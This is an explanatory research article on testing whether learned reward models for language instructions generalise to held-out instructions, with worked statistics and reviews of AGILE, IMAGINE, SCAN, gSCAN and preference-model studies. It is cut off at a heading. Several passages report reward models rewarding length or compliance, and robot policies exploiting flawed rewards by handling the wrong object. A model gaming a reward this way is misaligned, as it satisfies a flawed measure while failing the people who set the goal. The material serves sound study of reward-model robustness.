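# Do learned reward functions generalise to new goal instructions, and how can we test it?

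## What a reward model for instructions is, and what it might learn instead

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Each attempt receives a number, the reward, and training changes the system so that later attempts receive higher rewards. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and engineers have often written it by hand for each task. A household robot or a chatbot that takes requests in ordinary language needs a reward function for every request, and since about 2018 researchers have trained neural networks on examples to fill this role.

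A reward model for instructions is a learned function R(c, s) that takes an instruction c and an outcome s and outputs a number for how well s fulfils c. The outcome may be the final state of a room, a video of a robot, or a language model's response. Wu (2025) notes in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* that other writers call such a model a verifier or an evaluator. The instructions here are goal instructions, which state a result ("move the cup to the bed") and leave the steps open.

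A reward model is useful mostly for scoring outcomes for instructions outside its training data, because people have already judged outcomes for the instructions in it. Whether it generalises to new instructions is hard to test, since a network can score outcomes for them correctly even if its scores depend little or not at all on what the words mean.

### The reward model and the policy

The policy is the part that acts. In a robot, it maps camera images to the next movement; in a chatbot, it is the language model that writes the response. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between a policy and a reward function with the command "go to the fruit bowl". The reward function can be a fruit-bowl detector running on the robot's camera, and the same detector works in any house. The policy has to get the robot to the bowl, so it needs a new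 plan for each house. Fu and colleagues therefore kept phrases such as "turn left, walk down the hallway" out of their commands, because they describe the plan as well as the goal.

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) introduced an early system called AGILE. In their terms, the reward model learns what should be done and the policy learns how. Their intuition was that the "what" should generalise more strongly than the "how". The fruit-bowl example makes this plausible for new houses but gives less support for new instructions. A fruit-bowl detector is no help with "go to the laptop", and experiments are needed to find out whether a network trained on many other commands can score that instruction.

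### Why people learn the reward instead of writing it

Programming the reward by hand requires what Bahdanau and colleagues call a full interpreter of the instruction language, a program that can decide whether any state of the world satisfies any admissible instruction. Their example is "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere on the grid, in any orientation, and the blue blocks can be anywhere else. The programmer must anticipate all such variations for every instruction. In one of their tasks, 36 short instructions about arranging blocks had 390 million correct final states in total. A program could still have handled that task, as they concede, but handling ordinary language, which is vague, would first require a general solution to language understanding.

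Robots add a second obstacle, because a camera cannot report exactly where each object is, as a simulator can. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that programmed rewards rely on state variables that are often unavailable outside simulation. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), rewards on real robots usually come instead from people who label attempts one by one, or from hand-made formulas that break easily and take a long time to tune. A reward model needs only examples of fulfilled instructions, which take less work to collect than either alternative.

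### Three forms of reward model

The simplest reward model for instructions is a classifier of goal states, which outputs the probability D(c, s) that state s fulfils instruction c. AGILE trained its classifier on instructions paired with correct final states as positive examples and with states the policy had reached as negative ones. The policy earned a reward of 1 when D exceeded 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The choice of negatives strongly affects what the classifier learns. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) used a classifier over the first and last states of an episode, and took some of its negatives from episodes recorded under a different instruction. The same pair of states can then count as a success under one instruction and a failure under another, so the classifier cannot tell these cases apart from the states alone.

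Reward models for robot videos commonly output a progress score. Lee and colleagues' RoboReward models take a video of a whole attempt and a task description, and return a grade from 1 to 5. Partial credit helps a policy that seldom finishes the task. In their simulated tests, policies learned much faster from a learned progress score than from a learned success-or-failure score. Zhang and colleagues stress that progress depends on the task as much as on the image. A robot holding a mug has made good progress on "put the mug on the shelf" but none on "open the drawer".

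Chatbots call for a third form, because people find it hard to put an absolute grade on an essay or a piece of advice and easier to say which of two responses is better. A preference model learns from such choices. Most of them rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives as follows. Give each response a positive strength p, and let the first beat the second with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Write each strength as e raised to the power of the response's score, and the fraction becomes

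P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given c) = σ(R(c, y₁) − R(c, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here y₁ and y₂ are two responses to the same instruction c. If the model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a person prefers y₁. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. This penalty is 0.20 if the person preferred y₁ and 1.70 if they preferred y₂, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

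The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%. One can therefore add any amount to all the scores under one instruction, and a different amount under another, without changing any comparison within an instruction or the training loss (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026, *Poolwise*). So a response that scores 2.0 under one instruction has not necessarily followed it better than a response that scores 1.0 under another. In the *Poolwise* experiments with small models, training that ignored the average rating of each prompt's responses ranked responses within a prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%) but picked worse responses from a pool that mixed prompts. Tests that change the instruction and measure how a preference model's score changes need to account for this arbitrary offset.

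Each comparison in preference data is between two responses to the same prompt, so the training objective never directly compares one response under two instructions. A reward model that ignored the prompt and only recognised good writing could still rank a large share of these pairs correctly.

A zero-shot reward model is a general model prompted to grade the outcome, with no training on reward data. Lambert describes this practice for language models as LLM-as-a-judge. For robots, *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gives a video-language model a clip and a statement that the clip shows the instructed task being completed, then uses the log probability of the answer "True" as the reward.

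### A toy language of 100 instructions

The examples that follow use a small invented language in which every instruction to a robot has the form "put the [colour] [shape] on the [place]". The colours are red, blue, green, yellow and white; the shapes are cube, ball, cone, ring and star; the places are shelf, tray, chair and mat. That makes 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 instructions. The outcome is a photograph of the room after the robot has stopped.

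This setting is attractive because an interpreter is easy to write, so the right answer is known for every photograph and every instruction. Each instruction also has close neighbours. Eleven instructions differ from "put the red cube on the shelf" by a single word, since there are four other colours, four other shapes and three other places. A photograph of the blue cube on the shelf fulfils one of the eleven and is a near miss for the original.

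Suppose someone trains a reward model on some of the 100 instructions and tests it on the rest, and it nearly always scores the photograph of a success above the photograph of a failure. The hoped-for explanation is that the network has learned what the colour, shape and place words mean and can combine them in new ways, but there are five other possible explanations.

| Rival explanation | Example in or near the toy language |
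|---|---|
| Stored training examples | A test photograph is a near copy of one in the training data, and the network reproduces the stored verdict. |
| Instruction-blind score | Any object standing on furniture scores high and any object on the floor scores low, whatever the instruction. |
| Category-only rule | Under "put" instructions any object on any place scores high; under "open" instructions any open drawer does. |
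| Surface cue | The robot's arm was out of view in most training photographs of successes, and an empty foreground now scores high. |
| Knowledge from pretraining | The network could already match "a red cube on a shelf" to a picture before it saw any reward data. |

These can occur together, in any combination. A score is often instruction-blind because it relies on a surface cue. All 100 instructions in the toy language name the same kind of task, so a category-only rule gives the same scores there as an instruction-blind one. The scores can differ only when the test includes another kind of task, such as opening drawers.

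### What each rival looks like in real reward models

Reward models normally memorise training examples as they learn. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained copies of the same language reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a human preference dataset. For the vast majority of response pairs, copies trained on a pair ranked it correctly more often than copies that were not. Testing on a held-out instruction rules out the crudest form of memorisation, provided that the training data contains neither a rewording of the instruction nor the outcome paired with it.

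Testing a reward model on held-out instructions won't reveal whether it ignores instructions. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the problem statement from the input of reward models that grade solutions to mathematics problems. In one experiment, a reward model chose the best of 16 candidate solutions, and the chosen answers were right 66.5% of the time on average over four benchmarks. Accuracy was 66.1% with the problem deleted and 64.4% without any selection, so the model kept about four fifths of its benefit without seeing the problem. It did make some use of the problem statement, since replacing the numbers in it with random ones disturbed the scores more than deleting it did. Deleting the problem may have had little effect because a good solution restates much of it.

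Robot tests can have the same gap because the scene can reveal the task. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that removing the language input cut policies' success from 95.8% to 9.2% on one suite of simulated tasks, where the scene leaves open which of ten tasks the robot should do. On the other suites of that benchmark, success fell by at most 11.2 points, and on a second benchmark, where each scene identifies its task, it rose by about 2.7 points. The experiment tested policies, but the same reasoning applies to reward models. If every test room held one object and one piece of furniture, the toy instructions would carry no information, and a reward model that ignored them could still score perfectly.

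A category-only rule is harder to catch, because its score does depend on the instruction. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a clip in which the robot was told to place the onion in the big pot, but put an egg on the pot and left the onion on the table. The correct grade was 1 out of 5. The two RoboReward models gave 4 and 5, and two general vision-language models without reward training both gave 5. This clip was picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the error is, but *CriticHack* (2026) provides evidence that the error has consequences. Robot policies trained on a drawer task against the reward models Robometer and RoboReward-8B succeeded more often but also handled the wrong object more often, whereas training on the true reward increased only success. This is roughly what one would expect if the reward models detect that a drawer was opened but don't reliably distinguish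 which one.

Surface cues are best documented in language models. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, name response length and an overly agreeable tone as typical examples. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied too heavily on length and compliance (doing what the user asked instead of refusing) when judging unseen pairs. In a dataset with responses from 21 chatbots, which chatbot wrote the response was the strongest determinant of the reward model's performance. A reward model that relies on such cues can easily pass a test on new instructions. If people tend to prefer long responses, a rule that counts words will seem to generalise, because it can be applied to responses to any prompt.

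Unlike the other rivals, pretraining (the earlier training on large general collections of text, images or video) may yield scores that are entirely right, but reward training may not deserve the credit for them. Chen and colleagues compared their zero-shot method with Robometer, a trained reward model, on videos of 113 real robot tasks. They measured how closely the scores rose in step with the order of the frames, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The zero-shot method reached 0.94 with one open model, and Robometer reached 0.86. One weakness of this measure, which they point out, is that a score that is identical for every instruction can still follow the order of the frames in a successful video. Even so, the comparison makes it unsafe to credit reward training with everything a trained reward model can do. This may not matter to someone who only wants a working reward, but it matters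 a great deal when testing whether reward training generalises, because an instruction left out of the reward data, or the objects it names, may still have appeared in pretraining.

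## Choose which instructions to hold out

The simplest way to test a reward model on new instructions is to remove some instructions from the training data at random, then check how well the model scores outcomes for them. The 2018 grid-world system AGILE passed a test much like this. AGILE shows how an early reward model for instructions worked, and how little a random choice of held-out instructions can prove.

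### How AGILE learned its reward

AGILE's world is a 5 × 5 grid containing blocks in three shapes and three colours. The policy moves a cursor around the grid, picks blocks up and puts them down. In the main task, each instruction names a spatial relation, such as "put a red circle north of a blue square", where "north of" means in the cell immediately above. An instruction can describe a block by its colour, its shape or both, which makes 15 possible descriptions. Four relations between two different descriptions give 4 × 15 × 14 = 840 instructions. Another 150 relate a block to the cursor, for a total of 990.

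The reward model and the policy train at the same time. The positive examples are goal states from a fixed dataset, and the negative ones are states from a buffer of the policy's own attempts. The loss appears in an earlier version of the paper by Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction*:

L = average of −log D(c, g) over the dataset + average of −log(1 − D(c, s)) over the buffer.

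Here g is a goal state, s is a state from the buffer, and D is the reward model's output. A goal state with D = 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the loss, while a buffer state with the same score contributes 2.30.

This scheme labels every state in the buffer as a failure, including those that satisfy the instruction. Such states are rare early on, but they accumulate as the policy improves, and the loss then trains the reward model to reject correct outcomes. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the buffer states by D and discarded the highest-scoring ones. They called the share they kept the anticipated negative rate. A rate of 25% worked best, so only the lowest-scoring quarter served as negative examples. At higher rates the policy learned faster at first but began to get worse after 100 to 200 million steps. If the rate is too low, the filter removes the most informative negatives. These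 probably include near misses, such as a red circle above a blue triangle when the instruction was to put a red circle above a blue square, because near misses tend to score high.

When trained with the reward model on all 990 instructions, the policy succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. This took more than 100,000 goal states, or over 100 per instruction. With 8,000, about eight per instruction, the policy succeeded in 60% of episodes. A policy trained on a programmed reward, with the help of an extra prediction task, reached 99.9%. The reward model's agreement with the programmed reward peaked at 99.5%.

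Bahdanau and colleagues then tested generalisation in two ways. First, they removed 10% of the instructions from the training of both the reward model and the policy, and found the same performance on these instructions as on the rest. Second, they kept the instructions but changed the physics so that red squares could no longer move. Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. When they froze the reward model and used its scores to train the policy further, success rose to 69.3%.

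The red-square result supports their intuition that knowledge of what to do transfers better than knowledge of how to do it. It was an easy test for the reward model, though, because the instructions were all familiar (only the 10% hold-out tested new ones) and a correct final state looked the same as before. The three percentages also don't show whether the remaining gap came from errors in the reward or from the difficulty of retraining the policy.

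### Did AGILE "not just memorise"?

Bahdanau and colleagues concluded from the hold-out that AGILE "did not just memorise" its training instructions and had learned to interpret the instruction language in general. The hold-out does rule out memorisation in a narrow sense, because a lookup table of training instructions has no entry for a held-out one. The claim that AGILE learned to interpret the language in general is much stronger, and there are several reasons to doubt that the experiment supports it.

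The test probably measured the policy rather than the reward model. The main measure of performance is the share of episodes in which the policy succeeds, and a trained policy does not use the reward model to act. The result is only indirect evidence of how the reward model would score a new instruction. The 99.5% accuracy figure does not show this either, because it comes from training on the full set of instructions.

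Another is that most of the held-out instructions probably had an exact synonym in the training data. Bahdanau and colleagues don't say how they chose the 10%, but a random choice is the usual practice. They do note that differently worded instructions can mean the same thing. Every instruction in their grammar has such a synonym, since "a red circle north of a blue square" describes the same arrangement as "a blue square south of a red circle". The 990 instructions therefore have only 495 meanings. If 99 instructions are held out at random, 891 of the other 989 are in training, so any held-out instruction has about a 90% chance of having its synonym in training. A network still has to treat the two wordings alike to benefit from this, which is a more modest kind of generalisation than understanding a new goal.

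Looser overlaps are even more common. A grid with a red circle above a blue square fulfils 18 of the instructions, because there are three ways to describe each block (by colour, shape or both) and two ways to state the relation. Holding out one of the 18 still leaves that arrangement in training as a correct outcome for most of the others.

### What a random split leaves in the training data

Suppose a researcher randomly holds out 10 of the toy language's 100 instructions. Each colour word and each shape word occurs in 20 instructions, and each place word in 25, so every word must still appear in training.

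It almost never eliminates a pair of words either. "Red cube" occurs in four instructions, one for each place. The chance that all four are among the ten held out is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.005%.

There are 25 colour-shape pairs, so the chance that at least one is missing from training is about 25 times the chance for a single pair, or 0.13%. It would take about 750 random splits, on average, to get one that tests an unseen pair. On average, ten of the eleven instructions that differ from a held-out one by a single word remain in training.

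A random split can catch some errors. If "put the red cube on the shelf" is held out and the network reuses its scores for "put the blue cube on the shelf", it will give a high score when the blue cube is on the shelf, and a test that includes near misses will expose this. But the split cannot distinguish a network that has learned "red" and "cube" separately from one that has learned "red cube" as a single unit. A network that has learned 25 such units will pass the test but fail on any colour-shape pair that was not in its training data.

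AGILE's grammar is larger, so a missing pair is even less likely. Any two block descriptions occur together in eight instructions (four relations, each in two orders). If 99 of the 990 instructions are held out at random, the chance that some pair of descriptions never occurs together in training is less than one in a million.

### Combinations built into the network

AGILE's default network had a further advantage because it didn't have to learn how words combine. Bahdanau and colleagues assembled it afresh for each instruction from 12 modules: three for colours, three for shapes, five for relations and one for the cursor. For "a red circle north of a blue square", the circle module passes its output to the red module, and the square module to the blue one. Both results go to the north module, whose output determines the score. The instructions were formulas in a known grammar, so the correct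 order of assembly was always available. A held-out instruction was a new arrangement of modules that had already been trained.

They also tried a plainer design, in which an LSTM, a general-purpose network for sequences, processes the instruction symbol by symbol and adjusts an image network based on it. This design reached 97.5% success after training on the full set of instructions. They report no hold-out test for it, so we can't tell from this experiment whether AGILE handled new instructions because of what it had learned or how they had built it.

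Later that year, AGILE's first author worked with another group on *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018), which measured how much the design matters. They trained networks to answer yes-or-no questions about pictures of scattered letters and digits, such as whether an A is to the left of a B. A classifier of goal states has a similar task, since it also decides whether a statement is true of a picture. Their dataset, SQOOP, has 36 characters and four relations, which give 5,040 questions. They varied how many partners each character had in the training questions, from 1 to 18 of the possible 35, and tested on the remaining pairs. Both characters in a question always appeared in the picture, along with distractors that satisfied half of the question, so the test included near misses.

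Modules connected in a tree, much as in AGILE, solved every version, even the one with a single partner per character. The same modules connected in a chain did barely better than chance on that version, although they performed well when training covered every pair. FiLM, a general design closely related to AGILE's LSTM model, had an error rate of 34.7% with one partner and under 1% when training covered every pair. The average error rate of MAC, another general design, was 13.7% with one partner, 9.2% with two and 0.5% with 18.

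Good results on held-out combinations can therefore come from a network's architecture, or from training data that already covers most pairs. AGILE probably had both advantages. A reward model with a built-in grammar is just as useful if all its instructions follow that grammar, but its success is weak evidence that a general network trained on ordinary sentences would also generalise to held-out combinations.

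### A ladder of splits

A more informative split removes something specific from training. The levels below are ordered from easy to hard for a network that learns language only from its reward data.

| Missing from training | Toy example | What success rules out | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wording (paraphrase) | "Set the scarlet cube on the shelf", after training on "put the red cube on the shelf" | Lookup of the exact sentence | A stored rule for each familiar goal, plus knowledge of synonyms |
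| A combination of known words | All four instructions with "red cube" | A separate rule for each colour-shape pair | A grammar built into the network |
| An object word | All 20 instructions with "cone" | Word meanings that come only from the reward data | Pretraining, or a guess from the other words |
| A verb or relation | "Put the red cube under the chair", after training only on "on" | One fixed relation applied to whatever objects the instruction names | Pretraining, or a guess from the objects named |
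| A kind of task | "Open the drawer" | Rules that fit only "put" instructions | Pretraining |

The last column omits instruction-blind and category-only rules because choosing the right instructions to hold out does not exclude them. Excluding them requires near misses among the test outcomes.

**Paraphrase.** *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* describes a test at this level for a reward model called LOReL, using new wordings of six familiar tasks. A planner chose a simulated robot's movements to maximise LOReL's score. It succeeded 56% of the time with the original instructions, 47% when synonyms absent from the training instructions replaced both the verb and the noun ("shut cabinet" for "close drawer"), and 46% with volunteers' free rewordings. LOReL used a pretrained language model to encode the instructions. Without that model,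 the success rates were 40%, 17% and 21% respectively, so most of the tolerance for new wordings seems to have come from pretraining.

**New combinations.** Researchers have studied this level most, though usually in systems that output actions instead of rewards. An early case is SCAN, a 2018 dataset of navigation commands. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that networks were almost perfect on a random split of SCAN but very poor when the test required longer action sequences or new combinations with a word they had learned in isolation. A successor called gSCAN placed such commands in a grid world and kept a random split to check that models could learn the task at all. In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020), the baseline produced the exact action sequence only 23.5% of the time when the target was a red square, a new combination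 of properties. Training with extra, automatically recombined examples raised this to 78.8%. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021) reported that general-purpose models could largely solve the benchmark, so the early failures were not a permanent limit of neural networks.

In the toy language, a suitable split would hold out red cubes, blue balls, green cones, yellow rings and white stars in all four places. This removes 20 instructions, and every word still occurs in at least 16 training instructions. Training each colour with fewer shapes makes the test harder. At the extreme of one shape per colour, 20 instructions remain for training and 80 for testing. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) similarly adjusts difficulty by changing the number of partners in SQOOP. It also warns that high accuracy on SQOOP's held-out pairs is evidence about recombining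 simple spatial relations, not about compositional reasoning in general.

The most direct evidence on reward models comes from *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020). Its system, IMAGINE, acts in a two-dimensional world of animals, plants and furniture, with goals such as "grasp red cat". A program describes what happened in each episode, and the reward model learns from these descriptions without any pretrained language model. The training descriptions left out 64 of the 256 achievable goals. Some of these combined a known colour with a known object for the first time ("red tree"), and others combined a known verb with a known object or category ("grasp any animal"). Forty-four were about growing plants, although the training descriptions covered growth only in animals. The last eight contained the word "flower",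 which appeared nowhere in training.

The reward model generalised well to every group except the flower goals. The plant goals illustrate the difference between a reward and a policy. Animals in this world grow when given food or water, but plants grow only with water. The policy at first brought plants food and water equally often, whereas the reward model gave a positive output only when the plant received water. The reward model's input included how each object had changed since the start of the episode, so a growing plant probably looked much like a growing animal.

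The design of IMAGINE's reward model also helped it generalise. The model applies one small network to each object in turn and counts the goal as achieved if any object satisfies it. In a separate comparison, Colas and colleagues measured F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and missed successes and equals 1 when there are neither. This design scored 0.98 on training goals and 0.64 on test goals. A network that processed the whole scene at once scored 0.60 and 0.22, so it had not properly learned even the training goals. Plant growth accounts for 44 of the 64 test goals, so the test averages mostly reflect performance on those goals.

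**New object words.** IMAGINE's failure on "flower" is expected, because a word absent from the training data is an arbitrary symbol to a network without pretraining. The network has learned "red", so it can still partly judge "grasp red flower" by rejecting blue objects. For "grasp any flower", Colas and colleagues point out that it would have to infer by elimination that the one unfamiliar object is the flower.

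**New verbs and relations.** A new verb is easy to confuse with a paraphrase. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) classes a verb synonym as one kind of change and a new action on a familiar object ("rotate bottle" after "pick bottle") as another. In AGILE's grammar, an instruction can also use a new word to describe a goal already covered in training. If a researcher removed every instruction with "west of", each missing goal would still have an equivalent "east of" instruction in training, but a network without pretraining could not have learned what "west" means. The taxonomy also lists changes in an object's mass or friction. These matter to a policy but should not affect a reward model that judges only final states, because a cube's weight does not change whether it is on the shelf.

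**New kinds of task.** Many tests of "unseen instructions" don't include new kinds of task, and it helps when researchers say so. *Text-to-3D Policy* (2026), a paper on robot policies, does. All 15 of its task domains appear in both training and testing, with 20 training specifications and 20 different test specifications per domain. Training and test instructions use the same sentence templates with different values filled in, so the test covers neither paraphrases nor new kinds of task. New surroundings are a separate matter, which is why Fu and colleagues tested new tasks and new houses separately.

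### Why pretraining blurs "unseen"

The order of the ladder depends on the network learning its words from the reward data. Many current reward models start from a pretrained language or vision-language model, which has already been trained on many examples of "cone", "under" and "open the drawer". For such a model, a common object word that is missing from the reward data may be easier than an unusual combination of words that appear in it.

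Pretraining can inflate scores on new combinations too. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced some words in tests of new combinations with words absent from the pretraining data. Accuracy dropped drastically for pretrained models but not for models without pretraining, which confirmed an earlier finding by Kim and colleagues. Some of the pretrained models' apparent skill at combining words therefore came from earlier exposure to those words. The drop may overstate this effect, because pretrained models might handle unfamiliar strings badly for unrelated reasons.

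The same method works for reward models. In the toy language, one could replace "cone" with an invented word such as "dax", train on daxes in four of the colours, and hold out the red dax. Pretraining contains no information about red daxes, so to score them correctly, the model must combine "red" with a word it learned from the reward data. Invented words can't be used to test a new object word, because the model couldn't know what an undefined "dax" is. That test needs real words, and success is evidence about pretraining and reward training together.

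### Count instructions, not outcomes

The aim of testing on held-out instructions is to predict how the reward model will do on yet another instruction, and many photographs for one instruction provide little information about that. If the network has learned the wrong meaning of "cone", it may misjudge every photograph for that instruction. A test with 14 held-out instructions and 100 photographs for each therefore provides much less information than 1,400 independent measurements would.

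In the simplest case the model gets each instruction either right or wrong as a whole. If it succeeds on a share p of n instructions, the standard error, which measures how far p is likely to be from its true value by chance, is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At 80% success, the standard error is 0.11 with 14 instructions and 0.04 with 99, a tenth of AGILE's 990. A rough 95% range is two standard errors either way. With 14 instructions, the range is just under 60% to 100%, so the reward model could be mediocre or excellent. With 99, it is 72% to 88%.

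Real results are usually less all-or-nothing. With m outcomes for each of n instructions, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is

B / n + W / (n × m),

where B is the variance between instructions and W is the average variance among outcomes for the same instruction. More outcomes shrink only the W term. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026), for example, tests robot policies on seven new pairings of a known instruction with a known scene, with 30 attempts at each. At 80% success, the standard error would be 0.03 if all 210 attempts were independent and 0.15 if each pairing succeeded or failed as a whole. If half of the variance lay between pairings, it would be 0.11, much closer to the figure for seven measurements than to the figure for 210.

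The right unit to count also depends on the claim. IMAGINE's eight flower goals introduce only one new word, so they provide a single data point on how the reward model handles new words. The 20 held-out instructions in the toy split contain five new colour-shape pairs, and the four instructions that share a pair may well succeed or fail together. *Text-to-3D Policy* has 300 held-out specifications, which is a large sample for testing new values, but none of them tests a new kind of task. The average should also weight each unit equally. In AGILE, instructions that involve the cursor make up 15% of the language but about 25% of the generated episodes, so an average over episodes counts them too heavily.

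Published error bars often leave out the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few tasks. LOReL's success rates have margins of one to four percentage points, based on three training runs of 100 trials each, but the tests covered only six tasks. If each task counted as a single success or failure, the standard error of LOReL's success rate on tasks in general would be about 20 points.

Repeated training runs also matter because the same network can generalise in one run and fail in the next. On gSCAN's red squares, the baseline averaged 23.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 21.8 points. On the hardest version of SQOOP, MAC's average error rate was 13.7%, but 3 of its 15 runs had error rates of about 0.5%. A researcher who trained MAC once would have had a one-in-five chance of concluding that it had solved the problem.

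## Separate new instructions from new responses

Researchers who collect new prompts to test a language reward model usually also collect new responses from current chatbots. Suppose accuracy then falls from 80% on familiar data to 58% on the new test. The reward model may generalise poorly to the new prompts, or it may handle them well but score the responses wrongly because the new chatbots write in an unfamiliar style. Reward models can learn the style of the models that wrote their training responses. Training on more varied instructions would help in the first case, and training on responses from more models would help in the second.

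### A two-by-two design

The solution is to change the prompts and the responses separately. The models that wrote the training responses answer both familiar and new prompts, and so do some new models. This gives four groups of response pairs. The accuracies here are invented:

| | Responses from familiar models | Responses from new models |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts | 80% | 70% |
| New prompts | 76% | 58% |

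New prompts alone cost 4 points and new responses alone cost 10. If these effects simply added up, accuracy with both changes would be 66%. It is 58%, and the missing 8 points are called the interaction:

58 − 76 − 70 + 80 = −8.

Because of the interaction, no single figure describes how much of the fall is due to the prompts. New prompts lower accuracy by 4 points with familiar responses and by 12 points with new ones. This reward model generalises to new prompts as long as the responses resemble those it trained on, so a test with familiar responses would make it look safer than it is. A positive interaction can arise simply because guessing gets 50% of pairs right. If one change has already reduced accuracy to 55%, the other can't reduce it much further.

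Interactions are hard to measure because the estimate combines the errors of all four cells. With 1,000 independent pairs per cell, the standard error is 1.3 to 1.6 points for each cell but 2.8 points for the interaction. Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so a real test with shared prompts would need more data.

The four cells also have to be comparable, so the same judges should label all of them. The familiar cell needs freshly sampled responses, or memorised training pairs will inflate its score. New responses can be harder to judge as well as unfamiliar. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that language models used to check answers have more trouble detecting errors made by stronger models. One way to avoid this problem is to keep the responses fixed, as *RMGAP* (2026) does. It takes four responses and has a language model write a new prompt to suit each one, although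 these prompts may differ from those people write.

If new prompts cost almost nothing, the reward model may have generalised well, or it may simply be instruction-blind.

### Translated prompts and responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They note that GENIES, a benchmark from the same year, shifted prompts and responses together. They tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, on texts that each had two summaries, one of which people had preferred. They machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table shows averages over the three languages.

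| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts cost 2.0 points and translating the responses 6.6. Together they cost 7.9, slightly less than the sum, so the interaction was about +0.8. It lay between +0.5 and +0.9 in each language. (A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, attributes the 65.69% to random word changes, but in the original table it belongs to translated responses.)

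The calibration error measures how closely the reward model's confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring response, and a well-calibrated model is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. LeVine and colleagues sorted the comparisons into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by the number of comparisons in it. Translating the responses increased this error because the model became overconfident, whereas translating the prompts reduced it.

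In a separate experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with increasing frequency. When they garbled the responses slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy garbling, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on clean text. Overconfidence was therefore worst on responses that were only somewhat unusual. The researchers caution that it is unclear whether the original preference still applies after heavy garbling.

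Learned reward functions can avoid poor calibration on new responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a language-model judge on answers from four models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. Across 25,600 answers per run, the judge's average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers.

Garbling the prompts hurt the reward models' performance less than LeVine and colleagues expected, even when the prompts were completely random. They take this as a sign that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. This insensitivity is not entirely good for users. Nobody can check a summary against random words, so any accuracy above chance with random prompts must come from the summaries alone.

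Translation also doesn't make an instruction new. A French version of "put the red cube on the shelf" asks for the same result, so on the ladder of splits it is at most a paraphrase. In the summary data, the prompts contain different texts to summarise, but the goal is always a good summary. The 2-point loss mainly reflects how well the reward model handles a foreign language, which LeVine and colleagues suspect it learned in pretraining, so it doesn't show how large the loss would be for a new goal. The 6.6-point loss is better evidence that reward models judge unfamiliar responses less well, but its size may not carry over to a new chatbot that writes in English. Machine translation may also have blurred some of the differences that made one summary better.

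*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations of original or new prompts with original or new responses in a tightly controlled setting. Each prompt asked whether the language model agreed with a statement, and responses that agreed always counted as better than responses that disagreed. The new prompts used different statements, and the new responses were paraphrases of the original ones. An explicit reward model, which has a dedicated output for the score, ranked every pair correctly in all four combinations. An implicit reward model instead bases its reward on how much more probable training has made a response. The implicit model ranked every pair of original responses correctly, with both original and new prompts, but got only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs right.

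The implicit model's failure therefore comes entirely from the responses. The perfect scores on new prompts are weak evidence of generalisation, though, because agreement was the right answer to every prompt. A rule that rewards agreement regardless of the instruction would score 100% in all four cells.

In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on general chat data. Paraphrasing or translating only the responses reduced the explicit models' accuracy from 75.2% to 66.5% and the implicit models' from 64.6% to 60.2%. On maths and code tests, where prompts and responses both changed, the explicit models' accuracy fell to 62.1%, but the implicit models' rose to 72.0%. Which kind generalises better depends on what changes. The rise also suggests that an unfamiliar test can be easier than a familiar one, so comparing raw accuracies across test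 sets doesn't isolate the effect of novelty.

### New prompts from people

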